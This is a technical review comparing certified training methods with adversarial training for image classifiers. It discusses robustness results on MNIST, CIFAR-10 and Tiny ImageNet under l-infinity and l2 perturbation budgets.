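The comparison is between four certified methods (COAP, CROWN-IBP, IBP and Fast-IBP) and plain adversarial training, which used ten steps of the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. Fast-IBP is IBP with later refinements that shorten its ramp-up, including a normalisation step in each layer. COAP estimated its bounds from 50 random projections to save computation.

All methods used the same network on each dataset, except that Fast-IBP's version had the extra normalisation. The MNIST network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The CIFAR-10 network was a small residual network (one with shortcuts that skip layers) with 16 to 64 filters per layer, and the Tiny ImageNet network was a much wider residual network. COAP needed too much computation for Tiny ImageNet, so the results there include only the other three certified methods.

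De Bartolomeis and colleagues then ran the most computationally intensive version of AutoAttack on every network. It restarts its PGD attacks five times and also runs attacks that target each of nine wrong classes for each image.

This test uses no verifier, so a loose relaxation can affect the result only through the weights it produced during training. A certified score also depends on the verifier, sometimes heavily. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its published settings on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a linear relaxation proved only 46.3% of the test images robust, although 64.1% survived a PGD attack. Müller and colleagues had used a complete verifier on their own network with those settings and proved 62.8% robust. Most of the 16-point difference between the two certified scores comes from the verifier.

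A shared attack may still favour adversarial training, but the standard errors don't have this problem, because measuring them involves no attack.

### The results

The table gives each network's standard error and its attacked error, which is 100% minus its attacked accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figures are rounded to about a whole point.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | COAP | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
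|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 0.8% / 2.1% | 1.0% / 2.6% | 1.0% / 2.4% | 1.0% / 2.6% | 0.9% / 1.7% |
| MNIST, l2 0.75 | 0.6% / 3.5% | 3.0% / 10.0% | 6.0% / 12.5% | 7.0% / 14.5% | 5.3% / 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 17% / 38% | 34% / 43% | 36% / 50% | 42% / 53% | 36% / 48% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 15% / 30% | 40% / 45% | 74% / 78% | 62% / 68% | 84% / 85% |

De Bartolomeis and colleagues summarise the CIFAR-10 result as a gap of up to 25 points in standard error and up to 15 in error under attack, with both maxima coming from the l2 budget. Under l-infinity, the best certified network was COAP's, whose standard error was 17 points higher than the adversarially trained network's and whose error under attack was 5 points higher. The attack raised the COAP network's error by only about 9 points, compared with 21 for the adversarially trained one. The COAP network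 therefore classified far fewer images correctly without the attack, but was harder to fool on those it did classify correctly.

On Tiny ImageNet, the reported gaps reach 35 points in standard error and 20 points in error under attack, with perturbation budgets of 1/255 in l-infinity and 5/255 in l2. De Bartolomeis and colleagues show these results only in bar charts, though they tabulate exact errors for the other datasets.

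The gaps on MNIST were much smaller. The paper reports gaps of up to 2 points in standard error, and of 6 points in attacked error under l2. Under l-infinity, Fast-IBP was the one exception to the general pattern, with a lower attacked error than adversarial training (1.7% against 2.1%). The difference is about 40 images in a test set of 10,000, and the tables don't include the spread over repeated training runs.

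### Did tighter bounds train better networks?

Certified training researchers had expected the opposite, because loose bounds are often easier to train on. Jovanović and Balunović (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, say tighter relaxations are harder to train with because the loss jumps or reacts sharply to small changes in the weights. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) still describes IBP as having higher standard and certified accuracy than the more precise methods.

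COAP, the tightest of the four relaxations in the 2023 comparison, produced the best certified network under l2 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also had the lowest errors of the four on CIFAR-10 at the small l-infinity budget of 2/255.

A plausible reason for the l2 result is that IBP does not keep track of the attacker's total budget after the first layer. An l2 attacker has one budget for the whole image, so a large change in one corner leaves less for the rest. For example, a filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. If they all have size w, the interval for the filter's output has radius 27 × 2w/255 = 54w/255 under an l-infinity budget of 2/255. Under an l2 budget of 36/255, the radius is √27 × 36w/255, or about 187w/255, which is about three and a half times as wide. A real attacker would use up the whole l2 budget moving the output that far at one position, but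 the intervals allow it at every position at once. COAP traces each bound back to the pixels, so it applies the budget to the image as a whole.

The l-infinity ranking is less certain because the four methods differed in much more than their relaxations, and the methods with looser relaxations do considerably better with other settings.

### Uneven training

De Bartolomeis and colleagues took the training settings for each certified method from its original authors. On CIFAR-10, training ran for between 60 and 2,000 epochs (passes through the training set), depending on the method. Batch sizes also differed, so the number of weight updates, calculated here from the 50,000 training images, gives a better idea of how much training each method had.

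| Method on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Batch size | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 150 | 128 | about 59,000 |
| COAP | 60 | 50 | 60,000 |
| Fast-IBP | 160 | 128 | about 63,000 |
| IBP and CROWN-IBP | 2,000 | 256 | about 391,000 |

By this count, three of the schedules are almost the same length, and IBP and CROWN-IBP had over six times as many updates as adversarial training. Only COAP may have been at a disadvantage, because its budget was still rising for the first 20 of its 60 epochs, which left 40,000 updates at the full budget. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training had the fewest updates, about 39,000, compared with roughly 63,000 for Fast-IBP and 469,000 for the other two. Too little training therefore can't explain why the certified methods did worse.

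Poorly chosen settings could explain part of the gap. Adversarial training and COAP used ordinary stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10, while Fast-IBP used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Nobody had tuned the borrowed settings for these networks.

The comparison's networks for all three IBP-based methods were weaker than networks already published. At 2/255, its CROWN-IBP network had an error of 49.8% under attack, while the original CROWN-IBP paper had reported a network with a proven maximum error of 46.0% under any permitted change. The same was true of IBP (52.6% under attack, against a proven maximum of 50.0% for the network of Gowal and colleagues) and, narrowly, of Fast-IBP (47.6% against 47.2%). The published networks had different architectures, which may account for some of the difference.

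Kaulen and colleagues later ran an automated search of 300 trials per method on a seven-layer network. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, one of the resulting networks had a standard error of 23.2% and an error under attack proven to be at most 40.1%. The 2023 CROWN-IBP network had a standard error of 36.3%, which is 13 points higher, and its whole gap to adversarial training was about 20 points. Part of the improvement comes from using a different network, and part is an artefact of choosing the settings on the test images, which is common practice. When Kaulen and colleagues chose them on separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were almost always worse.

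### The same comparison on a stronger network

Small networks and untuned settings can worsen the results of adversarial training too. Mao and colleagues provide a useful check by training every method on the same seven-layer network, with normalisation throughout and systematically tuned settings. Their benchmark also includes the hybrid losses, which De Bartolomeis and colleagues left out although one of them, SABR, had already appeared. Mao and colleagues test the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and the certified ones with PGD plus an attack based on branch and bound. They judge the two tests to be about equally strong. The table shows their accuracies converted to errors, again with standard error first and error under attack second.

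| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Adversarial training | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.5% / 1.0% | 1.1% / 1.8% | 0.8% / 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 11.3% / 27.6% | 32.4% / 42.7% | 21.2% / 32.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 53.2% / 66.8% | 71.6% / 77.7% | 64.0% / 71.5% |

Adversarial training still has lower standard error and lower error under attack than certified training on both colour datasets, so the direction of the 2023 result does not depend on its small networks or borrowed settings.

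For methods that train on the bound without an attack, the robustness gap on CIFAR-10 is wider here than in 2023. CROWN-IBP trails adversarial training by 15 points in attacked error, three times COAP's earlier deficit. The stronger network and the tuning improved adversarial training's attacked error by about ten points, while the best attacked error from a pure bound was 42.7%, the same as COAP's in 2023. The small network used in 2023 seems to have limited adversarial training more than the other methods.

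The hybrid loss removes much of the difference. MTL-IBP's standard error is 10 points higher than adversarial training's on CIFAR-10 and 11 points higher on Tiny ImageNet, and its error under attack is about 5 points higher on both. The larger gaps from 2023 reflect how methods of that time trained on a bound alone, so they overstate the gap for certified training in general.

Certified training no longer beats adversarial training on MNIST at this budget. IBP in Mao and colleagues' benchmark is essentially Fast-IBP, and its error under attack is 1.7%, the same as in 2023. Adversarial training's error fell from 2.1% to 1.0%, lower than that of every certified method in the benchmark. Fast-IBP may have had an advantage in 2023 because only it had the extra normalisation, but the larger network and the tuning could equally explain the change in ranking. The case for certified training is better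 at larger MNIST budgets.

### The l2 gaps

The l2 results have had no such check. Mao and colleagues restricted their benchmark to l-infinity because, in their view, no deterministic certified training method scales to larger problems under other norms. The 2023 figures partly reflect this. Fast-IBP's standard error on CIFAR-10 was 84%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. The network had learned very little, so comparing against it mainly shows that the method failed under l2.

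This matters most for Tiny ImageNet, where COAP could not be included and the l2 comparison uses only the three methods that did worst under l2 elsewhere. Leaving COAP out of the CIFAR-10 comparison would have raised the l2 gap from 25 points to about 47 in standard error, and from 15 to 38 in attacked error, so the l2 gaps on Tiny ImageNet may be inflated in the same way. CIFAR-10 is the better guide to how much certifying an l2 bound raises error, although that estimate comes from one small network and one certified method that worked.

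## Does the gap grow with the size of the perturbation?

Most of the comparisons so far used small perturbation budgets, and the published results at larger ones seem to conflict. De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that COAP fell further behind adversarial training as the l2 budget rose. In other experiments, some from the same paper, networks trained on interval bounds caught up with adversarially trained ones as the l-infinity budget rose, and a few overtook them. The experiments differ in norm, relaxation, network, training schedule and purpose, and most of these differences matter.

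### COAP under larger l2 budgets

The most controlled test uses artificial data. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in ten-dimensional space a point lies on. The spheres' radii differ by 20, so a boundary halfway between them would classify every point correctly under any l2 budget below 10. De Bartolomeis and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 500 such points. In their plots, COAP does steadily worse relative to adversarial training as the budget rises, in both standard error and error under attack. They don't think a shortage of data explains this, because 500 points is a lot for a problem with ten dimensions.

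The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. The table lists the small residual network's standard accuracy first (to within about a point) and its accuracy under AutoAttack second, both converted from the reported errors.

| l2 budget | Adversarial training | COAP | COAP's deficit under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/255 | 85% / 78.3% | 78% / 76.7% | 1.6 points |
| 18/255 | 85% / 75.4% | 71% / 68.4% | 7.0 points |
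| 36/255 | 85% / 70.2% | 60% / 55.3% | 14.9 points |
| 72/255 | 83% / 61.4% | 43% / 37.0% | 24.4 points |

At the smallest perturbation budget, COAP is nearly as accurate under attack as adversarial training. An eightfold increase in the budget lowers standard accuracy by about 2 points with adversarial training and about 35 with COAP. On MNIST, COAP's accuracy under attack was 6.5 points lower than adversarial training's at a budget of 0.75 and 21 points lower at 1.25.

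The gap in percentage points can't keep growing, though. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time, and no attack can lower its accuracy. As the perturbation budget rises, every method's robust accuracy falls towards 10%, so the gaps between methods must shrink. CROWN-IBP and Fast-IBP had already fallen to 10% at the l2 budget of 72/255. A shrinking gap at a very large budget may therefore mean only that both methods are failing.

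### Interval bounds under larger l-infinity budgets

Four research groups compared adversarial training with interval-based training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and one also tested 16/255 and 24/255. The table again gives standard accuracy first and attacked accuracy second. PGD-10 is adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

| Comparison | Budget | Network and schedule | Adversarial training | Interval-based training |
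|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 8/255 | seven layers, 3,200 epochs | 79.7% / 24.1% | IBP: 49.5% / 34.8% |
| De Bartolomeis and colleagues | 8/255 | small residual network, 150 to 160 epochs | 76% / 30.2% | Fast-IBP: 46% / 32.5% |
| Mao and colleagues | 8/255 | seven layers, 240 epochs | 78.7% / 35.9% | SABR: 52.7% / 36.1% |
| De Palma and colleagues | 8/255 | seven layers, 160 epochs | PGD-10: 77.1% / 40.1% | IBP: 39.4% / 29.4% |
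| De Palma and colleagues | 16/255 | the same | PGD-10: 58.4% / 21.1% | IBP: 31.7% / 21.7% |
| De Palma and colleagues | 24/255 | the same | PGD-10: 40.0% / 15.1% | IBP: 23.5% / 16.7% |

At 8/255, interval-based training has higher accuracy under attack than adversarial training in three of the four comparisons. In those three, its accuracy ranges only from 32.5% to 36.1%, while that of adversarial training ranges from 24.1% to 35.9%. In the fourth, adversarial training does better and reaches 40.1%. The size of the gap depends mostly on how well the researchers did adversarial training.

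*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation* (2018) reports the largest win for certified training. Under attack, IBP trailed adversarial training by 3 points at 2/255 but led by almost 11 points at 8/255. The adversarially trained network did unusually badly, perhaps because it was trained for 3,200 epochs. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. Gowal and colleagues suspected overfitting in their largest adversarially trained MNIST network, which did worse than a smaller one. They also warn that their CIFAR-10 win holds only for the network sizes they tried.

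In the main results table of the same 2018 work, adversarial training beats IBP on MNIST at both 0.3 (96.3% to 93.9%) and 0.4 (94.5% to 89.7%), and its lead grows at every step from 0.1 upwards. De Palma and colleagues nevertheless cite that work as evidence that IBP also wins at these two budgets, a claim that may rest on the largest network, which was overfitted. The figures in the table come from PGD alone, with 200 steps and ten restarts, and PGD can miss many successful attacks on MNIST. For the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues at 0.3, Gowal and colleagues quote an accuracy of 93.0% under PGD, but AutoAttack later found 88.5%. The IBP network's certificate and PGD result together place its robust accuracy at 0.3 between 92.0% and 93.9%, whereas the adversarially trained network's 96.3% is only an upper limit, so these numbers don't show which of the two was more robust.

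Mao and colleagues tuned all their methods on one network, and their differences are much smaller. SABR's lead of 0.18 points over PGD training at 8/255 isn't secure, because the verifier certified only 35.34% of the images for SABR, while the PGD-trained network classified 35.93% correctly under attack. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS provably beats PGD training. TAPS is a hybrid that uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. Its certified accuracy was 93.95%, against an attacked accuracy of 93.83% for PGD training, so its guaranteed lead is only 12 images in 10,000.

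These wins are over plain PGD training, but the benchmark also includes EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training that changes how each update uses the gradient. EDAC kept 95.02% accuracy under attack on MNIST at 0.3 and 42.48% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than any certified method at either budget. It had no such advantage at 2/255, where it scored 72.42% and PGD training scored 72.41%. Plain PGD training evidently leaves more robustness to be gained at the larger budget, so it is easier to beat there.

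The results at 16/255 and 24/255 are harder to dismiss. At 24/255, interval bounds alone certified 16.6% of the test images for the IBP network, while the PGD-10 network classified 15.1% correctly under AutoAttack. A stronger attack could only widen this difference, because it can't lower the certified figure. The difference is also larger than the variation over five training runs, but the half-point difference at 16/255 is not.

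However, neither network is much use at 24/255. The IBP network labels fewer than a quarter of clean images correctly, and its accuracy under attack is less than 7 points above the 10% expected from guessing. Its IBP loss was 2.22, close to the 2.30 (ln 10) of a network that gives all ten classes equal probability. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, IBP did clearly worse than PGD-10 at the same perturbation size. Its accuracy was 3.8% under attack and 7.3% on clean images, compared with 6.2% and 23.6% for PGD-10.

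### Norm and relaxation

The difference in norms could explain the conflict, since COAP's growing deficit came from l2 and the interval methods' wins came from l-infinity. De Bartolomeis and colleagues report results for every method under both norms in an appendix, so we can check this. These are the accuracies they report under AutoAttack on MNIST with l-infinity budgets.

| l-infinity budget | Adversarial training | COAP | CROWN-IBP | Fast-IBP |
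|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 95.5% | 93.4% | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.4 | 67.9% | 19.4% | 88.0% | 89.6% |

COAP falls further behind as the perturbation grows under l-infinity too, so the norm alone doesn't explain the conflict. Gowal and colleagues found the same five years earlier with their own COAP-trained networks, whose accuracy under PGD fell from 97.1% at a perturbation size of 0.1 to 73.8% at 0.3. On the artificial spheres, COAP's deficit also grew under both norms.

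The relaxation alone doesn't explain why the gap closed either. Under l2 budgets on MNIST, Fast-IBP's deficit grew from 9 points at 0.75 to 31 at 1.0 and 63 at 1.25, much faster than COAP's. The gap closed only for interval-based methods under l-infinity. That makes some sense, because the permitted images under l-infinity form a box, which intervals describe exactly at the input. Intervals are loose under l2, and that looseness does more harm as the budget grows.

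On CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, Fast-IBP went from 10 points behind adversarial training at 2/255 to 8 behind at 4/255 and 2 ahead at 8/255. COAP was 5 points behind at 2/255, 10 at 4/255 and 8 at 8/255. The slight narrowing at 8/255 is probably a floor effect, since COAP's standard accuracy had dropped to 27%.

The MNIST table exaggerates the advantage of interval training, though. Adversarial training reaches only 90.5% in the table at a perturbation of 0.3, while Mao and colleagues got 93.8% with PGD training. Against that result, Fast-IBP's lead would shrink from 3.7 points to 0.4. Its 22-point lead at a perturbation of 0.4 is even less reliable. De Palma and colleagues make the same criticism of the baseline.

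### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training has its own problem at large budgets if it uses a one-step attack to save time. FGSM's single full-size step always lands on a corner of the permitted box, which finds a harmful image only if the loss changes almost linearly from the clean image to that corner. A network can learn to classify the corner images correctly while its loss stays high elsewhere in the box. Training then stops correcting those errors, and attacks with more steps succeed on nearly every image.

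De Palma and colleagues observed this catastrophic overfitting in PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, during 30 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training, while training accuracy under FGSM jumped. At 24/255, the network had lost all robustness to PGD by the third epoch.

N-FGSM, a remedy that takes little compute, adds random noise of up to twice the budget before the single step and doesn't clip the result to the budget. It works at moderate budgets. On the seven-layer network with the 160-epoch schedule, it kept 37.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, more than training with five PGD steps did. At 16/255 it averaged 7.1%, with enormous differences between runs, and at 24/255 it kept 0.2%. Its standard accuracy at 24/255 was 57.5%, the highest of any method at that budget, so the collapse can't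 be detected from standard accuracy alone.

Certified training should help, because a low IBP loss leaves no high-loss points for a longer attack to find. De Palma and colleagues also noticed that adversarial training with more attack steps lowers the IBP loss, although it doesn't optimize that loss. At 24/255 on the seven-layer network, the IBP loss was about 3.3 million after training with N-FGSM, 213,000 with five-step PGD and 26,000 with ten-step PGD. These values are far too high to certify anything, but the drop suggests that networks with tighter bounds also have a loss closer to linear inside the box.

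Adding the hybrid loss Exp-IBP to N-FGSM on the 18-layer network, with a weight α of 0.02, prevented the collapse. At 24/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 13.7%, compared with 12.4% for five-step adversarial training (PGD-5) and 15.8% for PGD-10. Each epoch took slightly less time than with PGD-5. The lead over PGD-5 is about the size of the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that Exp-IBP made training with a one-step attack about as effective as training with a five-step one.

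The same experiments include a simpler penalty, ForwAbs, which needs only one extra pass through the network. It pushes the width of the input box through the layers with every weight made positive and every ReLU removed:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda \sum_i \bar\delta^{\,n}_i, \qquad \bar\delta^{\,1} = 2\varepsilon\,|W_1|\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar\delta^{\,k} = |W_k|\,\bar\delta^{\,k-1}$$

Here n is the number of linear layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-pixel network from earlier, with a budget of 0.1, both hidden widths are 0.4 and the output width is 0.8. IBP gives an output width of 0.7 because it accounts for the ReLU cutting off the negative part of one interval. On the 18-layer network, ForwAbs kept 12.9% at 24/255, about the same as PGD-5.

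The benefit did not carry over well to other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the certified losses prevented the collapse at 20/255 and above but greatly reduced accuracy under attack at smaller budgets. ELLE, a regulariser that directly encourages a locally linear loss, did clearly better than the certified losses on CIFAR-100 at every budget, while they matched or beat it on CIFAR-10 from 20/255 upwards. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP made it collapse at 12/255. The researchers attribute this to MTL-IBP's extreme sensitivity to its weight in deep networks.

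### Depth and training length

De Palma and colleagues repeated the 30-epoch experiment on two shallower networks without shortcuts between layers. The table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, and the IBP loss of each network before training.

| Network | Initial IBP loss | Exp-IBP | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.7% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
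| Seven-layer network | 867,000 | 14.5% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| Five-layer network | 11,100 | 15.3% | 12.9% | 15.3% |

Exp-IBP improves as the network gets shallower, and with five layers it matches PGD-10. The initial losses suggest that this is because training has to shrink the bounds of the 18-layer network by many more orders of magnitude before they become informative, and the weight changes that do this also remove useful behaviour. Depth therefore explains part of the conflict between results, since interval training wins on networks whose bounds start out manageable.

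Longer training seems to help certified methods too, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. On the seven-layer network at 24/255, PGD-10 led Exp-IBP by 1.5 points after 30 epochs and by 0.4 after 160. Most of that change came from PGD-10 dropping from 16.0% to 15.1%, while Exp-IBP rose only from 14.5% to 14.8%. The long schedule also used a different optimiser, a gradual rise in the perturbation budget and a new value of α, so the extra epochs may not be the cause. With each method on its better schedule, pure IBP's lead over PGD-10 falls from 1.6 points to 0.7.

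Training length can't explain why COAP and IBP behave so differently in the 2023 comparison. Fast-IBP and COAP trained for about the same length of time on CIFAR-10, and at 8/255 Fast-IBP (32.5%) beat the original IBP (29.2%), which trained for much longer.

### Tuning for attacks or for certificates

Researchers usually tune certified training for certified accuracy and report attacked accuracy as a by-product. De Palma and colleagues instead tuned for accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, on the seven-layer network with the long schedule, they chose a very small Exp-IBP weight, α = 0.005, and the network had 76.3% standard accuracy and 38.4% attacked accuracy. The earlier *Expressive Losses* work had tuned its networks for certified accuracy, and the best of its published networks, with α = 0.5, had 36.5% accuracy under the same attack.

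The gain in standard accuracy is larger, at 22 points over the 54.3% that Mao and colleagues got from MTL-IBP when they tuned it for certificates at 8/255. But the interval bounds of the network with α = 0.005 certify no images, which defeats the purpose of certified training. The network is close to an adversarially trained one with a mild penalty on its bounds, and the network trained with PGD-10 was still 1.7 points more accurate under attack.

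At 24/255, the two aims favor similar settings. Tuning for attacked accuracy led to α = 0.75, close to training on the bound alone, and pure IBP did even better. Exp-IBP's attacked accuracy was 14.8% with N-FGSM as its attack and 16.5% with PGD-5. The interval bound seems to be the better training signal at this budget because short attacks have become unreliable, while at 8/255 a ten-step attack is still better.

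At small budgets, including the bound in the training loss mostly lowers robust accuracy. De Palma and colleagues trained the seven-layer network only on the one-step attack used in most of the published hybrid losses. At 2/255, this network had 74.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5 points more than the best published hybrid network. At 8/255, its accuracy fell to 0%, while the best hybrid had 36.5%. The ranking reverses largely because of catastrophic overfitting, which ten-step adversarial training avoids at both budgets.

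### Why a win on a shallow network is limited

A seven-layer network suits interval bounds, but adversarial training can use much larger networks, as Gowal and colleagues noted about their own result. Under the same attack at 8/255, with 20 PGD steps and no restarts, the best adversarially trained network known to them kept 47.0% accuracy, and their large IBP network kept 39.9%. The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, from 2017, had 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is higher than every certified or hybrid result at 8/255 described here. A comparison on one small network can show which training method makes better use of that network, but it is weak evidence of the best each method can achieve.

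EDAC beat plain PGD training by 6.5 points at 8/255 on the same seven-layer network, so the network isn't the only limit. Even at that depth, the usual baseline is well short of what adversarial training can do. Mao and colleagues point out that the best adversarial training still clearly beats the best certified training in both standard accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The same argument is less certain at 24/255. Going from seven layers to 18 did not help PGD-10, so more capacity may not help as much as it does at 8/255. De Palma and colleagues did not try EDAC or a wide network at 24/255. With either one, a gain of less than 2 points in robust accuracy would be enough to overtake pure IBP, and PGD-10's standard accuracy is already 16 points higher than pure IBP's.

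## How far apart are the best systems of each kind?

The gap depends mostly on whether both kinds of system must use the same network and training images. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained seven-layer network classifies 42.5% of test images correctly under attack, and the best certified network of the same design has a certified accuracy of 35.8%. Adversarially trained systems that used much larger networks and millions of generated training images had passed 70% under AutoAttack on the RobustBench leaderboard by 2023, with standard accuracy above 90%. The highest certified accuracy listed for the same budget in the 2026 papers on certified training is 40.4%.

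### The latest figures

Every network in the table except SortNet has the seven-layer convolutional design usual in certified training, and none of the networks, including SortNet, had extra training images. CC-Dist and AD-CERT are certified methods from 2026 that learn from an adversarially trained network, called the teacher. "Retuned" marks older methods for which Kaulen and colleagues found better settings. SortNet, from 2022, has an architecture that limits how fast its output can change with its input. A dash marks a score missing from these comparisons.

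| Benchmark | Training | Standard | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC (adversarial) | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.6% |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| | SABR, retuned | 82.0% | – | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC (adversarial) | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.5% |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
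| | IBP, retuned | 51.0% | – | 35.4% |
| | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD (CC-Dist's teacher) | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% of the first 500 images |
| | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 32.3% | 27.9% |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | – | 30.7% |

The EDAC scores come from Mao and colleagues, and the AD-CERT scores from Melis and colleagues. The scores for SortNet, CC-Dist and CC-Dist's teacher come from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*.

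The teacher's 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet is unusual for an adversarially trained network. CC-Dist's teachers on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 1.2% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, again on the first 500 images. The Tiny ImageNet budget is smaller, and that teacher trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, which probably made it easier to verify. The "about 0%" for EDAC is uncertain because it comes from only ten images. A network with a certified accuracy of 20% would score zero on ten random images about one time in nine.

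### Splitting the gap at 8/255

The headline gap between the two seven-layer networks is EDAC's attacked accuracy of 42.48% minus AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84%. AD-CERT's own attacked accuracy, 36.69%, lies between them and splits the gap in two:

$$42.48 - 35.84 = (42.48 - 36.69) + (36.69 - 35.84) = 5.79 + 0.85$$

The 5.79 points are the difference in accuracy between the two networks under AutoAttack. The 0.85 points correspond to 85 of the 10,000 test images, on which the attack failed but the verifier could not prove robustness. A perfect verifier could therefore raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points, so nearly all of the gap at this budget comes from how the networks were trained.

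The split is similar for the older hybrid MTL-IBP. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, EDAC leads it by 7.07 points, of which 6.46 lie between the networks and 0.61 within the certified one. (The two networks faced different attacks there, though of similar strength.)

The headline gap also limits EDAC's lead in robust accuracy. EDAC's robust accuracy is at most 42.48% and AD-CERT's is at least 35.84%, so the lead can't exceed 6.64 points. These figures don't set a minimum for the lead, but the true difference is probably not far from 5.79 points, since AutoAttack has been reliable on standard adversarial training.

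Adversarial training has less of an advantage over SortNet. SortNet's certified accuracy is 3.7 points higher than AD-CERT's attacked accuracy, so it is provably more robust than AD-CERT by at least that much. It is only 2.1 points below EDAC's attacked accuracy. SortNet's lead over AD-CERT does not hold at a budget of 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.9%, about 8 points below AD-CERT's.

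Standard accuracy differs far more. EDAC's is 25 points higher than AD-CERT's and 24 points higher than SortNet's. However, AD-CERT, the certified network, keeps a larger share of its correct classifications of clean images under AutoAttack, 68% compared with 54% for EDAC.

### Network size and generated data

Replacing EDAC with a RobustBench entry at 70% widens the headline gap from under 7 points to about 34. Network size and generated data could together account for at most the extra 28 points or so, four-fifths of the total. Their real share is likely to be smaller, because the leading entries also use longer and better training. These figures can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

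Some smaller comparisons suggest how network size affects accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues, trained without extra images, was 8 to 9 points more accurate than a seven-layer network trained with plain PGD, both on clean images and under AutoAttack. But the training also differed, and EDAC achieved most of the gain in accuracy under attack without a larger network. On Tiny ImageNet, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* compares the seven-layer teacher with an 18-layer one. The larger network had 50.9% standard accuracy instead of 47.2%, and 40.0% accuracy under PGD instead of 36.1%, although it was trained for less than a third as many epochs.

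Certified training has gained much less from larger networks. CC-Dist's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 74.0% when both teacher and student had 18 layers, more than 7 points lower than with seven layers. Kaulen and colleagues also tried networks with five and nine layers, and wider and narrower versions of the seven-layer network. The wide version did very well, but the ordinary seven-layer network also produced some of the best results, as did the five-layer network for two of the methods. They consider this experiment preliminary because they gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image, which may favour small networks.

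Generated images can help certified training too. They improve SortNet's results at 8/255, but none of the certified ReLU networks in the table were trained on them. Part of the 28-point gap might therefore disappear if both kinds of system were trained on the same data.

### Tuning over the whole trade-off

A single certified network represents only one point on the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, and a rival method may look worse only because its reported network is at a different point. Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts, the sets of networks that no other network in the search beats on one accuracy without losing on the other.

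Each front comes from an automated search of 100 trials, repeated from three random starts, for a total of 300 trials per method and benchmark. The search adjusted all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training budget and the weight on the bound. Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too long, so the search scored networks with quick, incomplete verifiers. The complete verifier then tested a selection of networks from the resulting front, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

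The table compares results from the earlier benchmark by Mao and colleagues with those of comparable networks from the new search, in that order. Each cell gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 → 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 → 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8 → 32.1 / 21.6 |
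| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 → 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 → 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1 → 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 → 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 → 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 → 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 → 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 → 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 → 39.8 / 30.7 |

Although CROWN-IBP is one of the older methods, it gained almost 9 points of standard accuracy and almost 4 of certified accuracy at 2/255. SABR gained even more on Tiny ImageNet, but partly because the baseline was low. De Palma and colleagues had already reached 38.7% standard and 25.9% certified accuracy with SABR in 2023.

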